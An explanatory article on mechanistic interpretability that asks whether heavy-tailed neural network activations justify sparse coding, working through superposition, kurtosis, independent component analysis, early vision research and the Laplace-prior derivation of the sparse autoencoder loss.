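# Do Heavy-Tailed Activations Justify Sparse Coding in Neural Network Interpretability?

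## What heavy tails, sparse codes and sparse autoencoders are

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does through the intermediate quantities it computes. Numbers inside trained networks often take extreme values more frequently than they would under a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Some researchers read this as a sign that only a few underlying causes are at work at any one time, which is one reason to expect the method to work. Whether they are right depends largely on which numbers they consider and how they define "few".

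### Activation vectors, directions and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of 512 numbers defines a point in a space with 512 axes. Most directions in that space do not line up with any single axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the view that most later work assumes, in which each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Only the step from strengths to vector is linear, and the strengths may depend on the text in a very complicated way. The best-known evidence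 comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from vision, in which adding a network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture of both.

Single coordinates, or neurons, often respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a transformer's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to), the axes have no obvious special status. In principle, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically.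 Such a rotation can still change a statistic computed over the coordinates.

### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activation vector has coordinates. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so in superposition some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. They explain that it can be worth tolerating because high-dimensional spaces hold enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, and because overlapping features disturb each other only when they are present together, which seldom happens if every feature is rare.

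"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to represent five features in two coordinates. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an even smaller case by hand. Take two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and store only their difference. A positive number means that feature one is present, a negative number means that feature two is present, and the read-out is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 this rule accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature,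 while the best linear read-out accounts for 50 per cent however small p is. Storing two features in one number therefore works well only if the features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear. Accordingly, the survey's formal definition of superposition requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

The resemblance between real inputs and the toy ones is an assumption. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) presents it as the hypothesis that each real input typically contains only a few of the many features a network could have learned.

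### The linear model and the sparse autoencoder

Written as an equation, the picture is

x = Dz + noise

Here x is the activation vector, D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and z is the list of coefficients, which give how much of each feature is present. The noise term is whatever the features leave unexplained. Under superposition the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more columns than x has coordinates. The equation then has more unknowns than constraints, so even with D known and no noise, infinitely many choices of z can produce the same x. A preference for sparse z, with few non-zero entries, allows one to choose between them.

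In practice nobody knows D either, so sparse coding estimates the dictionary D and the coefficients z together. It minimises the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty on z, usually the sum of its absolute values (the L1 penalty). This procedure "assumes a linear generative model of data", as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out, and does not test whether the data fit such a model.

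Classical sparse coding finds z for each input by an iterative search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single cheap computation. The plainest version comes from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*:

- encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix M, adds a bias b, and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the rows of M, each weighted by its coefficient in c. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes large coefficients, and α sets its weight relative to the first. Each row of M has fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the rows to match, which would lower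 the penalty without making the coefficients sparser. In probabilistic terms, the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior on the coefficients.

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with 512- and 1,024-coordinate residual streams from two small public Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues used separate encoder and decoder matrices and trained on 8 billion activation vectors, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They chose a simple encoder partly because a stronger, iterative method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Later designs mostly change how the encoder enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and drops the penalty, while a JumpReLU SAE penalises the number of non-zero coefficients (the L0 penalty) instead of their size.

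Shi and colleagues follow earlier work in calling the SAE's hidden units latents, which helps distinguish them from the network's features. Researchers hope to find out whether the latents match the features. An SAE can produce a reconstruction even when the features violate its assumptions, so finding a sparse code c does not by itself show that the coefficients z were sparse, or that z existed at all.

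### Kurtosis and what counts as a heavy tail

The usual measure of tail weight in this literature is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = E[(X − μ)⁴] / (E[(X − μ)²])²

Rescaling X leaves its kurtosis unchanged. Because kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, outliers dominate it and values within about one standard deviation of the mean contribute little. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. A distribution with positive excess kurtosis is called super-Gaussian.

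The most important case for sparse coding is a coefficient that is nonzero with probability p and, when nonzero, Gaussian with variance σ². Its variance is pσ² and its fourth moment is 3pσ⁴, so its kurtosis is 3pσ⁴ / (pσ²)² = 3/p.

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Exact zeros | How the tail falls off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | none | like a Gaussian |
| Logistic | 4.2 | none | exponentially |
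| Laplace | 6 | none | exponentially |
| Zero except with p = 0.1, then Gaussian | 30 | 90% | like a Gaussian |
| Zero except with p = 0.01, then Gaussian | 300 | 99% | like a Gaussian |

The last column shows a problem with the term "heavy-tailed". Statisticians normally reserve it for tails that fall off more slowly than an exponential. The Laplace distribution just misses this definition because its tails are exactly exponential. The coefficient with a kurtosis of 300 misses it by more, because its distribution is Gaussian apart from a spike at zero, and Gaussian tails fall off faster than an exponential. Interpretability researchers use the term more loosely, for tails heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance, and both distributions are heavy-tailed in that sense.

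Distributions with the same kurtosis can also have very different shapes. The Laplace distribution, a coefficient that is exactly zero half the time and Gaussian otherwise, and Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom all have kurtosis 6. The t distribution has a smooth, rounded peak and no concentration of values at exactly zero.

### Four distributions that share a name

When somebody reports that "activations are heavy-tailed", they may have any of four quite different sets of numbers in mind.

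| Set of numbers | Held fixed | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of one token's vector | token | coordinate |
| All values pooled | nothing | token and coordinate |
| One neuron or direction | direction | token |
| One SAE latent | latent | token |

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured kurtosis across the coordinates of one token's vector. They reduced it from 1657 to 3.1 by changing the attention mechanism and the optimiser, without making the model worse. A few outlier coordinates could explain the high initial value. If one coordinate in a thousand is enormous and the others are Gaussian noise, kurtosis is near a thousand, and Kaul and colleagues found that the same few coordinates are outsized whatever the input. A coordinate that is always large is little evidence about features that are active only on some inputs, and its variation from token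 to token might be perfectly Gaussian.

Pooling values across coordinates can create heavy tails even when each coordinate is Gaussian across tokens. If half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3, the pooled values have a kurtosis of 4.9, which is higher than that of a logistic distribution.

The values along one direction across many tokens are the most directly relevant to the linear model, because projecting x onto a direction gives a weighted sum of the feature coefficients plus noise. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong may therefore affect the distribution of these values.

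An SAE latent's high kurtosis comes partly from training, which pushes latents towards zero. A latent that takes one fixed positive value on 1 per cent of tokens and is zero elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 98, whatever the underlying activations look like. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the kurtosis of a learned direction's activations correlates with its interpretability, scored by how well a verbal description predicts where the direction is active. They found a weak correlation, reported as 0.24 in the text of their appendix but 0.15 in the accompanying table.

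### Three claims, and the question between them

The argument from heavy tails involves three claims that are easy to run together:

- Activations are super-Gaussian: a typical neuron or direction has a kurtosis above 3 across tokens.
- Feature coefficients are super-Gaussian: each entry of z has a kurtosis above 3 across tokens.
- Few features are active at once: for any one token, most entries of z are zero.

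If few features are active at once, their coefficients are almost bound to be super-Gaussian. For example, if 50 of 5,000 features are active on a typical token, the average feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens. A coefficient that is zero on the other 99 per cent, and symmetric around zero when active, has a kurtosis of at least 100.

It is less certain that sparse coefficients produce heavy-tailed activations, because adding independent terms together makes the tails lighter. If the terms have equal variance and equal kurtosis, the excess kurtosis of their sum is the excess kurtosis of one term divided by the number of terms. A Gaussian coefficient that is present 1 per cent of the time has an excess kurtosis of 297, but a neuron that mixes a thousand such coefficients with equal weights has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.3. A network with very sparse features could therefore have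 neurons that look nearly Gaussian.

The argument for sparse coding has to run these inferences in reverse, and neither reversal is valid without further assumptions. Activations might be super-Gaussian for some reason other than super-Gaussian coefficients. Super-Gaussian coefficients also need not include any zeros. If every coefficient follows a Laplace distribution, practically every feature is active on every token, and the most one can hope for is that a small share of the coefficients accounts for most of the vector. So the question is whether super-Gaussian activations are evidence that feature coefficients are super-Gaussian too, and also that few features are active at once.

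Some researchers think heavy tails justify sparse coding. Cunningham and colleagues reason that interference from many other features should add up to something roughly Gaussian, so directions that carry a feature should stand out by their "heavy-tailedness". Others argue for sparse coding without mentioning tails. Klindt and colleagues observe that any one image contains only a small subset of all possible objects, then rely on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Bricken and colleagues also start from sparsity, as a long-standing hypothesis about the world. A sceptic can answer that heavy tails may be a by-product of how transformers work. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), which is not part of this debate, lends the sceptic some support. According to its analysis, residual connections, which add each layer's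 output to the running vector instead of replacing it, preserve non-Gaussian components and can amplify them, whereas dense mixing without residual connections pulls activations back towards a Gaussian.

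## The case that heavy tails point to sparse features

The argument from heavy tails to sparse causes long predates large language models. It comes from vision science, where it had one striking success. Independent component analysis, a branch of signal processing, gives a reason to expect the argument to work more generally, and interpretability researchers have borrowed from both.

### Photographs and the visual cortex

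By the 1980s, vision scientists knew that simple cells, a common type of neuron in the mammalian visual cortex, each respond to a pattern of light and dark at one place, at one orientation and within a limited range of scales. They disagreed about why. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) looked for an explanation in the statistics of ordinary scenes. He took six photographs without buildings or roads and described each by the outputs of filters tuned much like simple cells. He varied how selective the filters were for scale, while keeping their number roughly equal to the number of pixels. For each setting, he measured the share of the total response variance that came from the most active 1 per cent of the filters, the most active 5 per cent, and so on.

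Whether a code is sparse depends on the images, as two artificial examples show. If an image consists of scattered dots, with 1 per cent of the pixels lit, a list of pixel values is a sparse description, while a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, needs almost every wave. If the image is a sum of ten waves, the Fourier transform needs only 10 numbers out of 65,536, and the list of pixel values is no longer sparse. For Field's photographs, the most active filters carried the largest share of the variance when their bandwidth was between about 0.5 and 1.5 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), which is about the same range as in real simple cells. Field warned that six images could not prove anything.

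In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) used 55 calibrated scenes and measured kurtosis instead of the share of variance. He proposed kurtosis, which is based on the fourth moment, as the signature of a sparse code. Like the share of variance, it peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cortical cells. Field also distinguished sparse codes from compact ones. A compact code, such as principal component analysis (PCA), describes every image with the same few units and drops the rest. A sparse code, which is what sparse autoencoders aim for, keeps all its units, but only a few respond to any one image, and a different few respond to the next.

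In both studies Field chose the family of filters in advance. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked in 1996 whether a search for sparseness would produce such filters by itself. They modelled a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, which is the same linear model as x = Dz, and minimised

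Σ (image − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over pixels. S is a penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient, σ is a scaling constant, and λ corresponds to α in the sparse autoencoder's loss. They tried three versions of S, which gave similar results. One was the absolute value, which sparse autoencoders later used as the L1 penalty. For each patch, the algorithm first finds the best coefficients with the basis functions held fixed. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to lower the total loss, averaged over many patches.

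Olshausen and Field took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, filtered them so that coarse patterns would not dominate the error, and cut them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, for about 400,000 patch presentations. Nearly all of the functions became small oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch, even though the cost function has no term for edges, orientation or locality. The functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times for simple cells.

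The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7.0 with the random starting basis functions to 20 after training. The coefficients were already heavy-tailed before training because the procedure that finds them pushes small ones towards zero whatever the basis functions are. Only the rise during training is therefore evidence about images.

Two further results strengthen the case. Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts, including overlapping, non-perpendicular ones, and it recovered the parts. They also ran PCA on natural patches. PCA uses only variances and pairwise correlations, and most of the patterns it returned look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. Scrambling the phases of the images destroys the edges but keeps the pairwise correlations, and PCA still returns nearly the same patterns. So the information about edges must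 lie in the statistics that a Gaussian description discards, which makes this a clear example of non-Gaussian structure leading researchers to something real.

### Why a sum looks more Gaussian than its parts

Olshausen and Field wanted statistically independent coefficients and treated sparseness as a way to get them. Independent component analysis (ICA) aims at independence directly. It assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent sources and tries to undo the mixing. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) summarises the principle, citing a 2000 tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja. By the central limit theorem, a mixture of many variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are the best candidates for unmixed sources. Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to natural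 scenes in 1997 and, according to their paper's title, found that the independent components are edge filters. This gives Olshausen and Field some support, but it isn't fully independent, because both methods reward heavy-tailed coefficients.

For kurtosis, one can work out exactly how much mixing costs. Take independent sources s₁, …, sₙ, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and write κᵢ for the excess kurtosis of sᵢ, so that E[sᵢ⁴] = 3 + κᵢ. A direction in activation space records a weighted sum

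y = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Then y also has variance 1, and aᵢ² is the share of that variance which source i supplies. Multiplying out y⁴ produces a large number of terms, but every term in which some source appears exactly once averages to zero, because the sources are independent and have mean zero. The terms that survive are the pure fourth powers and the products of two squares:

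E[y⁴] = Σᵢ aᵢ⁴(3 + κᵢ) + 3 Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ²aⱼ²

Since the squared weights add up to 1, the last sum equals 1 − Σᵢ aᵢ⁴. The terms 3Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ cancel, and subtracting the Gaussian value of 3 leaves

excess kurtosis of y = Σᵢ aᵢ⁴κᵢ

A source that supplies 10 per cent of the variance therefore contributes only 1 per cent of its own excess kurtosis to the total. The table applies this to 1,000 features that are each active 1 per cent of the time and Gaussian when active, which gives each an excess kurtosis of 297. One feature supplies the share of variance in the left column, and the other 999 supply equal shares of the rest.

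| Share of variance from one feature | Excess kurtosis of the direction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (all features equal) | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 74 |
| 100% | 297 |

When sparse features have equal weights in a neuron, its activations are nearly Gaussian, so this distribution does not rule out sparse features. For the activations to be as heavy-tailed as a Laplace distribution, a single feature has to account for about a tenth of their variance.

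If activations are a linear mixture of independent sources, the formula also implies that a direction with super-Gaussian activations must contain at least one super-Gaussian source, though that source need not ever be exactly zero. The sum Σᵢ aᵢ⁴κᵢ can never exceed the largest positive κᵢ, so a direction with an excess kurtosis of 50 must contain at least one source with an excess kurtosis of 50 or more. If every source has an excess kurtosis of 297, as in the table, one of them must supply at least 17 per cent of that direction's variance.

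To find the sources, ICA first centres and whitens the data, rescaling and rotating them until the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. After that, PCA can't distinguish one set of axes from another. ICA then rotates the axes to make the values along each one as non-Gaussian as possible. If all the κᵢ are positive and there are no more sources than coordinates, every local maximum of Σᵢ aᵢ⁴κᵢ puts all the weight on one source, so reaching any local maximum isolates a source.

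Superposition weakens that last step, because with more features than coordinates, no direction isolates one feature from all the others. Suppose that 5,000 such features, with equal variances, have random directions in a 512-dimensional space. Along one feature's own direction, the other 4,999 together supply about 91 per cent of the variance, and the excess kurtosis is about 2.7, far below 297. Along a random direction it is only about 0.18, so feature directions should still stand out, as Cunningham and colleagues expected. But a clean separation is no longer guaranteed, and recovering more sources than coordinates takes an extra assumption about the sources. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, assumed a Laplace prior on the coefficients.

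The central limit theorem, which explains why sums drift towards a Gaussian, requires sources with finite variance. *Power laws in NNs*, a forum post that treats power laws as a generalisation of sparsity, uses a generalised version of the theorem in which sums of sufficiently heavy-tailed variables keep their power-law tails. A nearly Gaussian neuron would be evidence against such heavy-tailed sources, but not against features that are usually off and take moderate values when on.

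### The argument reaches neural networks

An early sighting of heavy tails in interpretability came from a single neuron. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at different orientations. They looked most closely at one of them, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. On a logarithmic plot, the probability of each positive activation falls along a straight line, which means that the tail is exponential. They credit Brice Ménard as the first person they knew of to notice that many neurons behave this way. (*Beyond Gaussian*, a later forum post, reports good fits to language-model activations for logistic distributions, which also have exponential tails.)

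If a neuron's activation is zero 89 per cent of the time and exponentially distributed otherwise, its kurtosis is about 55. Part of that figure comes from the zeros that the ReLU creates, but the ReLU does not create the exponential tail, which is already visible in the values before it is applied.

More useful evidence comes from checking which images produce the activations in the tail. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and values near zero mostly from straight lines or images with no arc. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary probability plot, but when Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55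 per cent of the neuron's average output. They suspect that labelling errors and noisy images explain much of the rest. This neuron's largest activations therefore do correspond to its feature. But it is a single neuron, chosen because it was already interpretable, so it is better evidence that a sparse feature can come with a heavy tail than that heavy tails in general indicate sparse features.

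ICA offers a better test because it selects directions only by the shape of the distribution of values along them, so researchers can check afterwards whether the directions mean anything. Klindt and colleagues trace its use on word vectors back to WordICA, which Honkela and colleagues developed in the 2000s. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on 300-dimensional word vectors and found axes that they could label by their top words. The vector for "ferrari" has large values on the axes for cars and Italian things, and the vector for "kurosawa" has large values on those for film and Japanese things.

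In a word-intrusion test, which measures how far an unrelated word stands apart from an axis's top five words, ICA scored 1.57 and PCA 1.13. ICA-based vectors also did best on average at analogies and word similarity when all but the few largest components of each vector were set to zero. This second result suggests that the vectors are compressible, with a small number of components holding most of the usable meaning.

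Yamagiwa and colleagues' most persuasive result comes from running ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, using translations only afterwards to compare the axes. Many axes matched across languages, including one for ships and the sea, one for first names and one for plants. Matching axes is still a poor way to translate. On one set of vectors, it found the right word 19 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for a method trained on translation pairs. With PCA axes, the figure was under 1 per cent. Since whitened PCA and ICA vectors have identical variances and correlations, ICA's advantage over PCA has to come from the non-Gaussian part of the data.

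*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to activations inside language models, which are more complex than word vectors. It used a million residual-stream vectors per layer from each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han started from the observation that the dictionary directions of publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are much more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training does not directly reward non-Gaussianity along a direction. We would expect this difference from the superposition example above. But it does not establish that sparse features cause the heavy tails, because an SAE trained to produce sparse codes may favour heavy-tailed directions whatever their origin.

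ICA's own directions were even more non-Gaussian, and Liu and Han found many of them interpretable when they annotated random samples by hand. More non-Gaussian directions tended to need less surrounding text to activate, which made them easier to explain from examples. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing, a benchmark of how well a few directions predict a given concept. It recovered many directions close to SAE ones, along with others that no single SAE latent captured well. ICA directions often responded strongly across a set of related tokens, while SAE latents more often responded to isolated ones. Two methods that exploit non-Gaussian structure can therefore imply different levels of sparsity for the same underlying feature.

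A distribution can be non-Gaussian because it is lopsided, has two peaks, or has heavy tails, and ICA may respond to any of these. Its successes therefore support the claim that non-Gaussian directions tend to be meaningful, but they are weaker evidence for the narrower claim about heavy tails.

### What the argument has to assume

Inferring a heavy-tailed source from a heavy-tailed direction depends on the sources adding up linearly. Without linearity, the inference can fail badly, since a coordinate equal to the square of a Gaussian variable has an excess kurtosis of 12 even though the variable itself is not heavy-tailed. Klindt and colleagues argue that training a network to classify makes its representation linear in the underlying variables if the mapping from variables to activations is invertible and training reaches the best possible solution. Their direct evidence is modest. The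 pattern in the elephant and pink-ball example held across about ten more examples, whereas adding raw pixels did no better than a baseline.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, at least for language, where a feature for French text and a feature for French articles obviously occur together. Dependence changes the formula. Even if the sources are uncorrelated and symmetric around zero, the excess kurtosis of y can gain an extra term,

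3 Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ²aⱼ² Cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²)

which is positive when sources tend to be large at the same time. The contribution of independent sources fades as their number grows, but this one does not. With 1,000 equally weighted sources whose squares have a covariance of 1, it adds about 3 to the excess kurtosis, and with a million sources it still adds about 3. Anything that makes all the coefficients large or small together, such as variation in the overall length of the activation vector, can thus produce heavy tails in every direction. Liu and Han happen to remove variation in length, because they divide each vector by its length before running ICA. They did so to make the fitting stable: on GPT-2 Small it raised the number of layers that met their strict convergence test from 2 to 8 out of 12.

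Finally, the argument needs a measurement along the right direction, but a search for directions with high kurtosis will find some even in pure Gaussian noise, because it can point an axis straight at a single data point. With 50,000 points in 300 dimensions, the numbers Yamagiwa and colleagues used for each language, this alone yields an excess kurtosis of about 1.8. Practical versions of ICA usually replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, which greatly reduces the influence of single points. Accidents of this kind would also differ between languages, so they cannot explain why separately trained English and Japanese word vectors both have an axis for ships and the sea.

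## How a Laplace prior leads to the sparse autoencoder's objective

The usual way to recover more features than there are coordinates is to assume that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. With Gaussian noise, this assumption leads to squared error plus an L1 penalty, the training loss of the simplest sparse autoencoder (SAE). This derivation is the closest link between heavy tails and SAEs, but one can minimise the loss without believing that the coefficients are Laplace-distributed. Several later SAEs that outperform the original correspond to quite different distributions.

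### From the prior to the penalty

Take the linear model x = Dz + noise, and suppose that the noise in each coordinate is independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance s². For a given z, the density of x is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2s²)

Suppose also that the coefficients are independent and that each follows a Laplace distribution with scale b, so its density is proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/b). The joint density of z is the product of these densities, so it is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This is the prior, the distribution of z before x is observed.

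By Bayes' rule, the density of z given x (the posterior) is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2s² + ‖z‖₁ / b + constant

The most probable z, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, is the one that makes this sum smallest. Multiplying everything by 2s² does not move the minimum, so the MAP estimate also minimises

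‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with λ = 2s²/b

This is the sparse coding objective. The penalty is larger when the data are noisier or the coefficients are typically smaller. In most SAEs the coefficients cannot be negative, so the matching prior is the exponential distribution, the positive half of the Laplace. The penalty stays the same, but the optimization is restricted to z ≥ 0.

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, gives the same formula in different symbols. He and Field had already run the algorithm on photographs before he interpreted its loss in terms of a Laplace prior, and he credits Harpur and Prager with noticing that the loss's two terms amount to a noise model and a prior. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) derives the formula again in response to Bayesian cosmologists who had used the resemblance between the L1 penalty and a Laplace prior to criticise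 L1 methods. The paper argues that their central argument misapplies this resemblance.

The λ used in SAE training is usually weak evidence about how the coefficients are distributed. The loss fixes only the ratio 2s²/b, so λ = 0.4 is equally consistent with s² = 0.1 and b = 0.5 or with s² = 1 and b = 5. Researchers usually don't estimate either quantity, but adjust λ until a convenient number of latents is active. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe sparsity in interpretability as typically a design choice, whereas in classical compressed sensing it is an unknown property of the data.

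### Where the zeros come from

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single direction d of length 1. Write u = dᵀx for the readout, which measures how far x extends along d. Up to a constant, the objective is then

(u − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope is zero at z = u − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best choice is z = 0. With s² = 0.1 and b = 0.5, λ is 0.4, so a readout of 1.0 gives a coefficient of 0.8 and a readout of 0.15 gives 0. For non-negative coefficients, the rule is ReLU(dᵀx − 0.2), which is an SAE encoder with one latent and a bias of −0.2. So with only one feature, the standard encoder computes the MAP estimate exactly.

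Coefficients can be exactly zero because |z| has a sharp corner at the origin. Moving z slightly away from zero improves the fit by at most 2u per unit but increases the penalty by λ per unit, so z stays at zero when the readout is small. A smooth penalty barely increases near the origin, so any non-zero readout gives a non-zero coefficient.

Olshausen lists three penalties that he and Field tried: the absolute value, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²). His memo omits the inner minus sign from the last, evidently by mistake, since that version would reward large coefficients. The logarithmic penalty corresponds to a Cauchy prior when its weight is 2s². The table compares the Cauchy prior with the Laplace prior and with a Gaussian prior of the same variance as the Laplace, all with s² = 0.1.

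| Prior | Penalty | Readout 0.15 | Readout 1.0 | Readout 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 0.5 | z² | 0.13 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| Laplace, b = 0.5 | absolute value | 0 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | log(1 + z²) | 0.13 | 0.90 | 4.96 |

The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance and much heavier tails than the Laplace, yet it produces no exact zeros. Its tails leave large coefficients almost unchanged. Exact zeros depend on the prior's shape at its centre, which is a problem for any argument that uses this derivation to get from heavy tails to sparse codes. The vision results do not single out the Laplace prior either, because Olshausen and Field found similar edge-like functions with all three penalties. *Representation Learning via Cauchy Convolutional Sparse Coding* builds on the Cauchy version with a method for reconstructing natural images that applies the one-coefficient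 rule repeatedly to every coefficient.

When directions overlap, the penalty also determines which code is chosen among those that fit equally well. Suppose x = (1, 1) and the dictionary contains the two axes and the diagonal between them, all of length 1. With almost no noise, a Gaussian prior favors the code with the smallest sum of squares, which uses all three directions, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. A Laplace prior favors the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, which puts 1.41 on the diagonal and nothing on the axes. Lewicki and Sejnowski describe this contrast for overcomplete dictionaries in general, with the Laplace prior leading to a code that uses a subset of the directions and the Gaussian prior to one that uses all of them.

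### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

The derivation assumes that D is known. To learn D as well, one would ideally choose the dictionary that makes the data most probable, averaging over every possible z. Olshausen explains that this average takes too much computation, so his algorithm with Field instead uses the value at the single best z. He considers this reasonable when the noise is small and the prior is smooth with a single peak. According to the memo, Bell and Sejnowski's version of independent component analysis solves the same problem but makes the average easy to compute by assuming that there is no noise and that D has as many directions as the data has coordinates.

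Keeping only the most probable z discards a lot of information about the posterior. In the example above, a readout of 0.15 gave a MAP estimate of exactly 0. Under the same assumptions, the posterior mean of z is about 0.09, and the probability that z is exactly zero is 0, because the Laplace prior is continuous. So a MAP estimate of zero does not imply that the coefficient is absent under the model.

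The dictionary directions also need a fixed length because the method relies on a single best z. Olshausen calls this constraint "rather ad hoc", since using a distribution of possible coefficients instead would add a term to the loss that already limits the directions' growth. In preliminary tests of that approach, he found no significant differences in the solution, although he still fixed the lengths.

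A point estimate also makes it hard to learn the prior from the data. Olshausen suggests giving each coefficient its own scale, but warns that his approximation may then drift towards flat priors, which penalise nothing and allow perfect reconstruction. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) keeps the Laplace prior but replaces the point estimate with a full Gaussian distribution over the coefficients for each data point. The best scale for each coefficient is then its average absolute size under those distributions. A standard SAE uses a point estimate and doesn't learn separate scales. With unit-length directions and one λ for all latents, it applies the same prior to common and extremely rare features.

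The encoder is a further simplification because it computes the coefficients in a single pass instead of by iterative search. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that when basis functions overlap, a sparse code uses only those it needs, so the coefficients are no longer a purely linear function of the input. In the three-direction example with λ = 0.4, an iterative search puts 1.21 on the diagonal and nothing on the axes. A single pass that uses the dictionary directions as encoder weights gives 0.8 on each axis and 1.21 on the diagonal, because each latent is computed without subtracting what the others already explain. The reconstruction is then about (1.66, 1.66) instead of (1, 1).

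A trained encoder can avoid that particular mistake by learning different weights, but O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that it cannot avoid all such mistakes. Their theorem covers inputs with up to K active features, where K is at least 2, mixed into fewer coordinates than there are features. An encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity must get some of the codes wrong, even where compressed sensing guarantees that perfect recovery is possible. This is because the encoder's output before the nonlinearity is a linear function of x, so it spans no more dimensions than x, while the correct codes span more. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code such an encoder can give and the optimal one.

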